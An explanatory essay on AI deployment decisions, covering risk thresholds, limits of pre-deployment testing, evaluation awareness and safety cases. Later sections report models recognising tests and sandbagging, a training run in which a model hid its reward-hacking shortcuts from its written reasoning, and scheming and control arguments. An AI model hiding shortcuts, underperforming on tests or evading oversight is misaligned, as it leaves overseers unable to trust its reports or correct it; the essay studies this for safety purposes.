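Jeffrey illustrated how to use such a number with a skater who wonders whether the ice on a lake will hold. She thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and she would enjoy an afternoon's skating as much as she would dislike a soaking. Weighting each outcome by her degree of belief gives 4 in favour and 1 against, so she should skate. The same method applies to deploying a model, although the possible gains and losses are much less evenly matched.

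Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe for the proposed deployment, *B* the benefit of deploying it if it is safe, and *L* the loss if it is not. Count not deploying it as zero. The expected value of deployment is then

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

which is positive only if *p*(*B* + *L*) is smaller than *B*. The developer should therefore deploy only if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The skater's gain and loss are equal, so her threshold is one half. If *B* is 1 and *L* is 10,000, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 1 in 10,000. A model that is 99.9% likely to be safe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, about ten times the threshold. Deploying it would have an expected loss of about 9, nine times the gain from a safe deployment.

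*L* is the average loss if the model is unsafe, which may be much smaller than the worst case. If an unsafe model would lead to a disaster only one time in a hundred, a disaster with a loss of 1,000,000 adds 10,000 to *L*. On a marginal-risk view, *L* excludes harm that people would have done anyway with other models, and *B* should then exclude benefits they would have got from those models. The threshold depends on whose losses count. A company worth 100 times what it would gain from a release can lose at most 100 times that gain. If it considers only its own money, its *L* is 100 and its threshold is about 1 in 100, a hundred times looser than the threshold for everyone affected.

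### Uncertain losses, waiting and ranges

Nobody knows *L* for a frontier model with much accuracy. Suppose that the analysts think it could be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, and consider these equally likely. The expected value depends on the average loss, which is 37,000, so the threshold should be about 1 in 37,000, assuming that *p* is the same whichever loss is correct. This is almost four times as strict as the threshold of 1 in 10,000 that the middle estimate gives, because the highest estimate makes up most of the average.

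The formula also compares deploying now only with never deploying, but a developer can usually wait. Suppose *p* is 1 in 20,000 and *L* is again 10,000. The model passes the threshold, and deploying it now has an expected value of about 0.5. Now suppose one more test would catch 90% of unsafe models and never reject a safe one, and the delay would reduce the expected value by 0.1. If the developer runs the test and deploys only a model that passes, the expected value rises to about 0.85, because the test removes most of the risk. The developer should wait, even though the model already passes the threshold.

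With this test available, immediate deployment is the best choice only if *p* is below about 1 in 90,000. Below that point, the loss from delay exceeds the harm the test would prevent. Between 1 in 90,000 and about 1 in 1,100, the developer should run the test and deploy the model if it passes. Above 1 in 1,100, the test is not worth running and the developer should withhold the model.

Waiting has this value only if new evidence arrives that could change the decision, so a pause without testing only delays deployment. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the chance to learn more is a reason to hold off on developing wild land, because the development cannot be reversed. The same reasoning applies most strongly to publishing a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

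Deciding what to do is harder when nobody can settle on a value for *p*. People with the same test results can reasonably disagree about it. In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero give the example of an image classifier that labels a Siberian husky as a wolf. Two people know that the classifier has a good test record, but only one is a dog trainer, and she rejects the label because of what she knows about huskies. With a new kind of model, it may be unclear whose background knowledge is the right one to use. Philosophers say that someone has an imprecise credence when a range of probabilities represents their state of mind better than any single number.

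Suppose the range for *p* runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. The threshold of 1 in 10,000 falls inside this range, so the range alone doesn't settle the decision. Analysts who are willing to give weights to the values in the range can average them. If they give half the weight to each end, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold, so the developer should withhold the model.

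Analysts who cannot justify any weights could judge each option by its worst expected value across the range. For deployment this is about −9, so the developer should again withhold the model. Jeffrey objected to a related rule, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, because people who follow it act as if this were the worst of all possible worlds for them. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said there was no account of when. Such a rule also gives a lot of power to whoever has the highest estimate that the others will take seriously. If everyone else's range stops at 1 in 20,000, one analyst who extends it to 1 in 5,000 can block the release.

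Levi's own proposal, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), was more permissive. An option is acceptable if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. Here both deploying and withholding qualify, so the executive has to choose on other grounds. Levi allowed a cautious person to break the tie by comparing the worst outcomes, which would favour withholding. But an executive who wants to launch might break it the other way, and the evidence would not show that she was wrong. A company that expects such ties can decide in advance how to break them.

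### Assuming until shown otherwise

Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed rules of this kind in *On Presumption* (1983). A presumption requires people who know one fact and have to act to proceed as if another were true, unless they have sufficient reason to believe it is not. For example, many courts treat someone who has been missing and unheard from for seven years as dead, so that the family can settle the estate. The judge need not believe that the person is dead. This is acceptance in Cohen and Bratman's sense, except that the judge doesn't choose the premise.

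Ullmann-Margalit thought that a presumption could be justified because it is usually true, because acting on it wrongly does less harm than the opposite mistake, or because it makes a procedure work better. The presumption of innocence depends mainly on the second reason, since convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The same reason could justify presuming that new models are dangerous, even if most of them turn out to be harmless. OpenAI makes this kind of presumption when it treats a model as past a capability threshold because it cannot rule this out.

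A presumption needs a standard of proof, which sets how much evidence is enough to overturn it. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the harm of convicting an innocent person is ten times the benefit of convicting a guilty one, the formula for deployment gives a threshold of 1/11 for the probability of innocence, so a court should convict only if guilt is more than about 91% likely. Weighing the stakes once can therefore set a standard of proof for a whole class of cases.

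Courts also want more than a high enough probability. Cohen, in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, yet it would seem unjust to find against him without evidence about him in particular. A company can adopt a similar rule that requires tests of a new model, even if *p* is lower because earlier models of about the same size did no serious harm.

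A standing rule lets customers and regulators know in advance what a model has to pass, and see whether the developer followed the rule. A rule is also harder to change under pressure than an estimate. An executive whose launch is waiting can ask her analysts to reconsider a risk estimate of 1 in 8,000, and no experiment would show that a revised figure of 1 in 12,000 was wrong. Turning a failed test into a pass is much harder if the company chose the test and the passing score beforehand. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend setting limits on risk in advance for a similar reason, to prevent motivated reasoning. With a rule, the company also doesn't have to claim to know more than it does. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

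But rules account poorly for differences in stakes. Criminal courts use the same standard of proof for a stolen bicycle as for a murder, and a company that applies one standard to all its deployments will be too strict in some cases and too lax in others, like the tester who has to satisfy both Jeffrey's vet and his doctor. Rules also make it harder to see the odds, because once people accept a premise they tend to stop keeping track of how likely it is to be false. If a report depends on twenty independent premises that are each 99% likely to be true, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is false, but an executive who sees only twenty accepted statements can't tell.

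### Two models under one rule

Suppose a developer's rule is to assume that a model can break into a defended company network unaided, and not to release it, unless it fails all 20 trials set in advance.

The first model succeeds in 6 of the 20 trials, so the rule forbids release. Weighing the probability leads to the same decision, because the analysts put the probability that a public release would be unsafe at 0.3, far above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. They do not need an accurate estimate, since any figure above the threshold would lead to the same decision.

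The second model fails all 20 trials, so the rule allows release. But the analysts know that attackers could run the model for longer and with better tools than the trials allowed, and they put *p* at 1 in 500. With *B* at 1 and *L* at 10,000, a public release has an expected value of about −19, so the developer should not make one. Suppose it could instead offer the model to fifty vetted security companies, for half the benefit and with an *L* of only 100. The threshold would then be about 1 in 200, so the limited release would be worthwhile even if *p* stayed at 1 in 500. A developer that weighs the probability would therefore make only the limited release, whereas the rule allows both because it depends only on how the model did in the trials.

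The developer could improve its rule by demanding more or harder trials before a public release, but it would need to consider the odds and the stakes to decide how much more to demand. The estimate of 1 in 500 is also weak, because twenty failed trials cannot establish anything so precise and most of the figure comes from the analysts' judgement about what attackers would do. If an honest range ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 50, the executive would again have to decide which way to lean. The developer should therefore use the formula when writing and revising the rules, but be reluctant to let a new estimate of *p* relax them when a launch is close. An estimate that supports more caution than the rule requires is less suspect, because nobody at the company gains from inventing it.

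### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Some industries state acceptable risk as a number. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on Koessler and colleagues, report that in American aviation the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable.

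Koessler and colleagues considered whether frontier AI could have limits of this kind. For example, a limit might be that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They found such a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do and only indirectly limits the harm. But estimates of risk are less reliable than measurements of capability. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and that risk estimates inform deployment decisions without determining them.

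Experts were cautious about setting risk thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts tended to reject a single threshold for unacceptable risk (average score −0.67). Thirty-two percent neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or at least numerical ranges, the largest neutral share for any of the 98 statements. The experts agreed much more strongly that a company should examine a model further before deploying it if the model exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). A participant in a parallel public consultation objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

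The comparison with older industries has met similar doubts. An OECD.AI article also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, about a discussion at the AI Action Summit, put the aviation figure under the heading "Beware the analogy". One reason for caution, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), is that some settings where people now use AI, such as emergency response, have no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate, and society has never agreed on one.

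Developers have not adopted numerical limits on overall risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. The framework describes severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not state what probability of that harm is acceptable. In January, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identified the lack of agreed criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent problem. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that thresholds remained largely qualitative or based on capabilities. It gave the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase that identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

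Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to produce the missing numbers in more detail. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and the average harm from a success. They added up the extra harm due to AI across all kinds of attack, then adjusted the total for how widely the developer makes the model available.

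Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the expected extra harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. They describe the inputs as their own illustrative estimates, and the $1 billion benchmark comes from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. Across the whole range of starting estimates, the extra harm from public access exceeded $1 billion a year. The percentage for restricted access was less robust, although a developer would need that figure when choosing its customers. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

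Anterola and colleagues say that their proposed minimum rule for cyber risk would stand even if their estimates of harm changed. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. In tests of models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models in the comparison had done it. To avoid a false alarm from one lucky run, they required the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. Although they set out to base thresholds on expected harm, they settled on a standing rule with a simple test for cyber risk. They also say that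 no existing body could enforce it across companies.

Governments have not set a number either. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that each society publicly decide on an acceptable failure rate for high-risk uses of AI, and that developers then show statistically that their systems meet it. It found that no major jurisdiction had publicly set such a rate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate risks and to leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out such margins. The code also accepts estimates in words, so a developer can describe a risk as "moderate" without giving a probability to compare with a threshold.

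## How much can testing before deployment show?

Before release, most of a developer's evidence about a model comes from tests. Ideally, the testers draw their trials at random from the requests that real users will send, the trials are independent, and someone can reliably tell when the model has failed. Tests of frontier models fall short of all three conditions, and even ideal tests could not rule out very rare failures.

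### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Let *r* be the proportion of uses in which a model fails. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures usually ask which value of *r* would have given a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have passed all *n* trials less than 5% of the time.

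| Trials without failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

So 30,000 clean trials are compatible with 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot show this. If the model fails once during the tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Expensive tests are usually run fewer times, so the bound is much looser. If a model never succeeds in 20 attempts to break into a company network, its developer can rule out only success rates above about 14%.

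### The failure rate and the probability that a model is unsafe

The failure rate *r* is different from *p*, the probability in the decision formula that the model is unsafe for the proposed deployment. Suppose analysts are 99% sure that a model has no dangerous fault, and expect any such fault to appear once in a million uses. A model with this fault would pass 30,000 trials 97% of the time, so a clean run lowers *p* only from 1% to 0.97%. If the model does have the fault, it would appear about once a day after release. If the fault would instead appear once in a thousand uses, the same clean run would practically rule it out. Testers often don't know which kind of fault to expect.

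The failure rate doesn't measure harm either. A hundred rude answers a day might be tolerable, while one set of working instructions for a dangerous virus might not be. Failures can also spread, because once someone posts online a wording that gets past a model's refusals, thousands of people can use it the next day. The earlier failure rate is then a poor guide to the later one.

### Lessons from aircraft software

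Engineers encountered these limits decades ago, when software began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

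They found that repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement did not help enough. In one program they examined, six successive versions had reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. They estimated that 17 bugs would have to be removed before the program met a similarly strict target, and that finding the last one would take 42 years even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

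Developers can also combine several safeguards. If a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 1,000 and a filter misses one in 100, together they should let through one in 100,000, provided they fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same reasoning for aircraft, where several teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. They concluded that no feasible test could establish independence at the level required. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. A disguised request may likewise get past both the model and the filter, so developers need to test them together.

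Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that every value of *r* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of (1 − *r*)ⁿ over all these values is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of *m* more clean trials after *n* clean ones is therefore

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is almost one half. A model that has passed 30,000 trials has about an even chance of passing another 30,000, and about a 3% chance of completing a first day of a million uses without a failure.

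Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. But they found that confidence in a program running far longer than it was tested has to come mostly from that prior knowledge. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million more. Before the test, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

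A developer's good record with earlier models doesn't help much either. If all ten of its earlier models were safe and we know nothing else, the probability that the next one will be safe is 11/12. That figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but developers release new models largely because the new ones can do more.

Testing an AI model is much cheaper than test-flying an aircraft, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million automated trials may be feasible for short questions, though not for tasks that take days. But someone or something has to judge each answer. If an automated grader detects only half of the failures, three million trials with no detected failures are no stronger evidence than 1.5 million with a perfect grader.

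### Conservative Bayesian inference

If the conclusion depends so heavily on prior belief, the testers need a defensible way to state that belief. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) doubted that experts could supply a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Weather forecasters and bookmakers can judge probabilities well because they soon learn whether they were right. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn those products' true failure rates, and the same is true of people who assess frontier models.

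Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the expert, who states only the beliefs that the evidence can support. The analyst then finds, among the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the worst prediction. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) published an early version of the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

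In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the expert states only the probability that the software has no dangerous fault. Suppose this is 50%, and the software in a fleet of cars then runs for a year without a dangerous failure. A fault that appeared often would almost certainly have caused a failure by now, and an extremely rare one would probably not cause a failure next year either. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, with about a 41% chance of causing no failure in a year. Even then, the probability of another year without a dangerous failure is about 83%. If the expert had started at 90%, the worst-case probability would be about 97%.

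Passing a test gives less assurance the further a forecast extends beyond it. Over a very long period, the worst-case probability of avoiding a dangerous failure falls back to the analysts' original confidence that the model has no dangerous fault. For example, if analysts are 90% sure that a model has no such fault and it passes 30,000 trials, the worst-case probability of a first day with a million uses and no dangerous failure is about 91%, only about one percentage point higher than without the trials.

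Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to cases where experts give probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate, and to software that has already failed some of its tests. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. For instance, if a prior assumes that any fault would appear very often, a few clean trials would rule the fault out and make the software look nearly perfect, even though the assumption sounds pessimistic.

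They also report that small departures from independence can change the results considerably. That is a serious problem for AI tests, which often consist of many variations on a few scenarios. If 1,000 trials are reworded versions of 50 scenarios and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the testers have only 50 independent results, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 6% rather than 0.3%.

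### When tests differ from use

If a bridge holds twice the traffic it will carry, engineers know it can also hold lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. A program can handle a difficult input and fail on an easy one, because its failures depend on particular combinations of events rather than on the amount of stress. Similarly, a model that withstands an expert's most elaborate attack may fail on an odd request from a teenager, so testers cannot assume that a model that passes hard tests will also pass easy ones.

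Tests need to match the mix of cases in real use, which nobody knows before release. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how to adjust a confidence bound when real use differs from the test. The effect can be large. If only 30 of the 30,000 trials without a failure concern laboratory work with viruses, the failure rate on such requests could be almost 10%. If 1% of real requests are of this kind, a million uses a day could produce about 950 failures from these requests alone, nearly ten times as many as the overall bound seemed to allow.

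Tests can also understate what a determined user would achieve because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, a model's capabilities depend on the prompts it is given and the tools and other software connected to it. More trials of the same kind would not correct this, since they would only measure more precisely what the model can do with the testers' setup.

Tests also become less informative when models get too good at them. If the best models answer 98% of a benchmark's questions correctly, the benchmark is saturated, and it can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far more capable one. It also can't help rule out danger any more. A developer could once argue that its model couldn't do the benchmark's tasks and so couldn't do the harder, dangerous thing. Now the developer needs harder tasks, which may take longer to build than the next model takes to train.

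### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Such a model might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary conversations and long coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the person seemed to need the answer or only wanted to see how the model would respond. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

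The main measure is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive releases, the figure rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

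Small differences between companies mean less than this trend, because the scores depend on which transcripts and questions are used. For example, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for one model understated the awareness of some others, which is a case of a test failing to draw out an ability.

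Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. But they cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signals of being tested changed its behaviour on safety-related tasks. They report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

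In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the trials as tests, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. Even if those 3,000 are representative, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 100 failures a day to 1,000. The actual number of failures would be lower if the model also mistook some real users for testers.

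METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and agreed that the risk was very low. It disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

Testers can try to make their trials look more real, for example by deleting the last reply in a real conversation and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model in the original conversation still affected the scores after they had replaced the last nine messages.

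### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, or that it is getting a good grade in training without doing the task properly. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but among the shortcuts the model took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

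*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% fall was in how often the model used terms related to cheating, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. An evaluator who counted only the terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. The run was small and did not produce a model for release. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

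The same could happen with evaluation awareness. If training discourages a model from writing "this looks like a test", developers will see fewer such remarks whether or not the model has stopped noticing tests.

### What tests establish well

A single success proves that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, the developer knows that it can, even if many other attempts failed. Test results are therefore much stronger grounds for withholding a model or strengthening its safeguards than for concluding that a release is safe.

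Tests can also provide good evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially when the model fails at something much easier than the task people are worried about. If a model with good tools and expert help cannot complete the first stages of an attack, it is very unlikely to complete the whole attack. Unlike a low failure rate, such an inability remains just as reassuring as more people use the model, much as Strigini and Povyakalo's fault-free software never fails however long it runs.

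*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies this reasoning to scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues aims that its developer does not share. The tests measure whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and get around oversight, both of which scheming would require. A model that fails them is very unlikely to scheme successfully, so the developer does not have to find out whether it would want to. The argument assumes that the model is trying to pass, which is easier to accept for a weak model than for one that can recognise a test and might have a reason to fail it.

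Comparisons between models are also more reliable than estimates of a single model's failure rate. Suppose the old model fails 20 of 10,000 trials and its successor fails 60 of the same 10,000. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the developer has good evidence that something got worse, even if the trials represent real use poorly. An improvement is harder to interpret, because newer models are better at recognising tests. If failures had fallen from 60 to 20, the new model might be safer, or it might have noticed more often that it was being tested.

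## What does a safety case establish?

Before a developer releases a model, someone has to explain why the test results, together with everything else the developer knows about the model, its safeguards and its users, are good enough for that particular release. Test results alone do not settle the question. In several older industries, engineers write this explanation down as a safety case.

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Offshore oil companies and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the 1980s. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it has met it, whereas regulators previously told companies which rules to follow. The newer approach suits a technology that changes faster than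 anyone can write rules for it, but it also means the company argues for the safety of its own product.

### A small case and its defeaters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets out the conditions and assumptions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Readers of a safety case should presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

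Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help someone without laboratory training to grow a dangerous virus. The scope is six months of public access through the developer's own servers, on the assumption that nobody steals the model's weights. The case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A novice would need help with diagnosing failed experiments | Interviews with twelve virologists | All twelve said that novices get stuck there |
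| The model cannot diagnose failed experiments | It solved 8% of 200 problems, even after extra training on experts' worked answers | Virologists solve 70%, and such training normally brings out any ability a model has |
| The model will not gain this ability within six months | Better tools raised earlier models' scores by at most 10 percentage points | A score of 18% would still be far too low to be useful |

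These sub-claims do not yet prove the top claim. A model that can't diagnose failed experiments might still help the novice in another way, such as finding them a trained accomplice. The developer must therefore also claim that it has considered every serious kind of help, a premise that engineers call a side-claim. This is often the weakest part of a case, because it concerns what the developer has not thought of. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed the general structure that this example follows. They expected that developers would also find it hard to show that their testers were about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies.

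A defeater is a doubt that would break one of these steps if true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types, any of which could affect the claim that the model cannot diagnose failed experiments. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an outside tester getting the model to solve 60% of the problems. An undermining defeater is a doubt about the quality of the evidence, such as the possibility that graders marked correct answers wrong when the wording was unusual. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. If the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, its score of 8% is accurate but is poor evidence of what it can do.

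The developer could answer this last doubt by pointing to the extra training, which should have brought out a hidden ability. Clymer and colleagues considered this kind of training the best available check in 2024, but listed ways it could fail, such as having too few worked answers or an advanced model resisting the training. A developer that cannot answer the doubt can change its plan, perhaps by offering the model only to vetted laboratories, and rewrite the case to match.

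### Why the robber will not steal the diamond

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety by comparing them to reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. An argument may rely on the model's inability to cause harm, as when the robber is an infant who cannot steal anything. It may rely on safeguards that control the model, as when the robber is in jail, or on the model's trustworthiness, as when he is someone who does not steal. It may also rely on deference to AI advisers, as when the head of a security company has said that the diamond is secure.

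A developer that argues from inability or control does not need to believe that the model is trustworthy. In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model is untrustworthy. Testers look for the most effective way a hostile model or user could cause a catastrophe, and the developer has to show that the safeguards would stop it.

Accepting the trustworthiness argument means believing that the model will behave well even when it could do great harm, which is trust only in the predictive sense. The developer needs evidence from a wide range of situations and a reason to think the good behaviour will continue after release. Clymer and colleagues saw two main obstacles. Users as a group will try harder than testers to make the model misbehave, and a rare input that no tester tried might cause it to behave disastrously. They thought overcoming these obstacles would probably take fundamental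 advances in research.

To defer to an AI adviser, a developer has to believe that the adviser is trustworthy, which means honest as well as competent. The developer would need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser before relying on its opinion of another model.

Inability and control arguments also rely partly on good behaviour. The developer with the virus case has to assume that the model did not or could not hide its ability. Safeguards often depend on staff who respond to alarms, and on managers who will let them switch off a profitable product.

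Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would begin with arguments from inability and move on to control, trustworthiness and finally deference as models became more capable. The first of these moves has already happened for cyberattacks, because OpenAI has revised its view of Astra's cyber ability and can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

### Assurance 2.0 and the doubts that remain

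A reader can follow every step of a safety case and still be unsure whether the case is good enough. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method of building and judging cases. Each step of reasoning should, as far as possible, be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This forces the writers to state their side-claims, which gives critics something definite to challenge.

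Evidence also has to do more than fit the claim. It should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A result near 1 means strong support, and a result near 0 means almost none. Suppose that a model without the ability to diagnose failed experiments would score as low as 8% in 95% of cases. If a model with the ability would also score this low 90% of the time, because it recognises tests and holds back, the measure is about 0.03 and the test is nearly worthless. If the extra training is so effective that a capable model would score this low only 5% of the time, the measure is 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements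 such as "low" or "high" to exact figures, but the comparison is useful either way.

Their standard for a finished case is indefeasibility, which they take from philosophical work on justified belief. The people responsible must have dealt with every doubt they identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them. A later version, which Barrett and colleagues quote, requires that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision".

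The later wording makes the standard depend on the stakes, so the same argument could be indefeasible for a release to a few vetted laboratories but not for a release to everyone.

Doubts that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case is no longer indefeasible if such doubts may exist. Nobody can check for them directly, so assessors have to judge how thoroughly people looked for them. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem with a claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test for a kind of attack that has not been invented, so the case relied on monitoring after release. Anyone who doubts the monitoring then has to assess the risk from attacks they cannot describe.

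### Seven premises and a confidence of 17%

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. They focused on the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. Staff would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each of these three sub-claims depended on a piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, which made six premises. The seventh was that the three stages would follow one another without delay.

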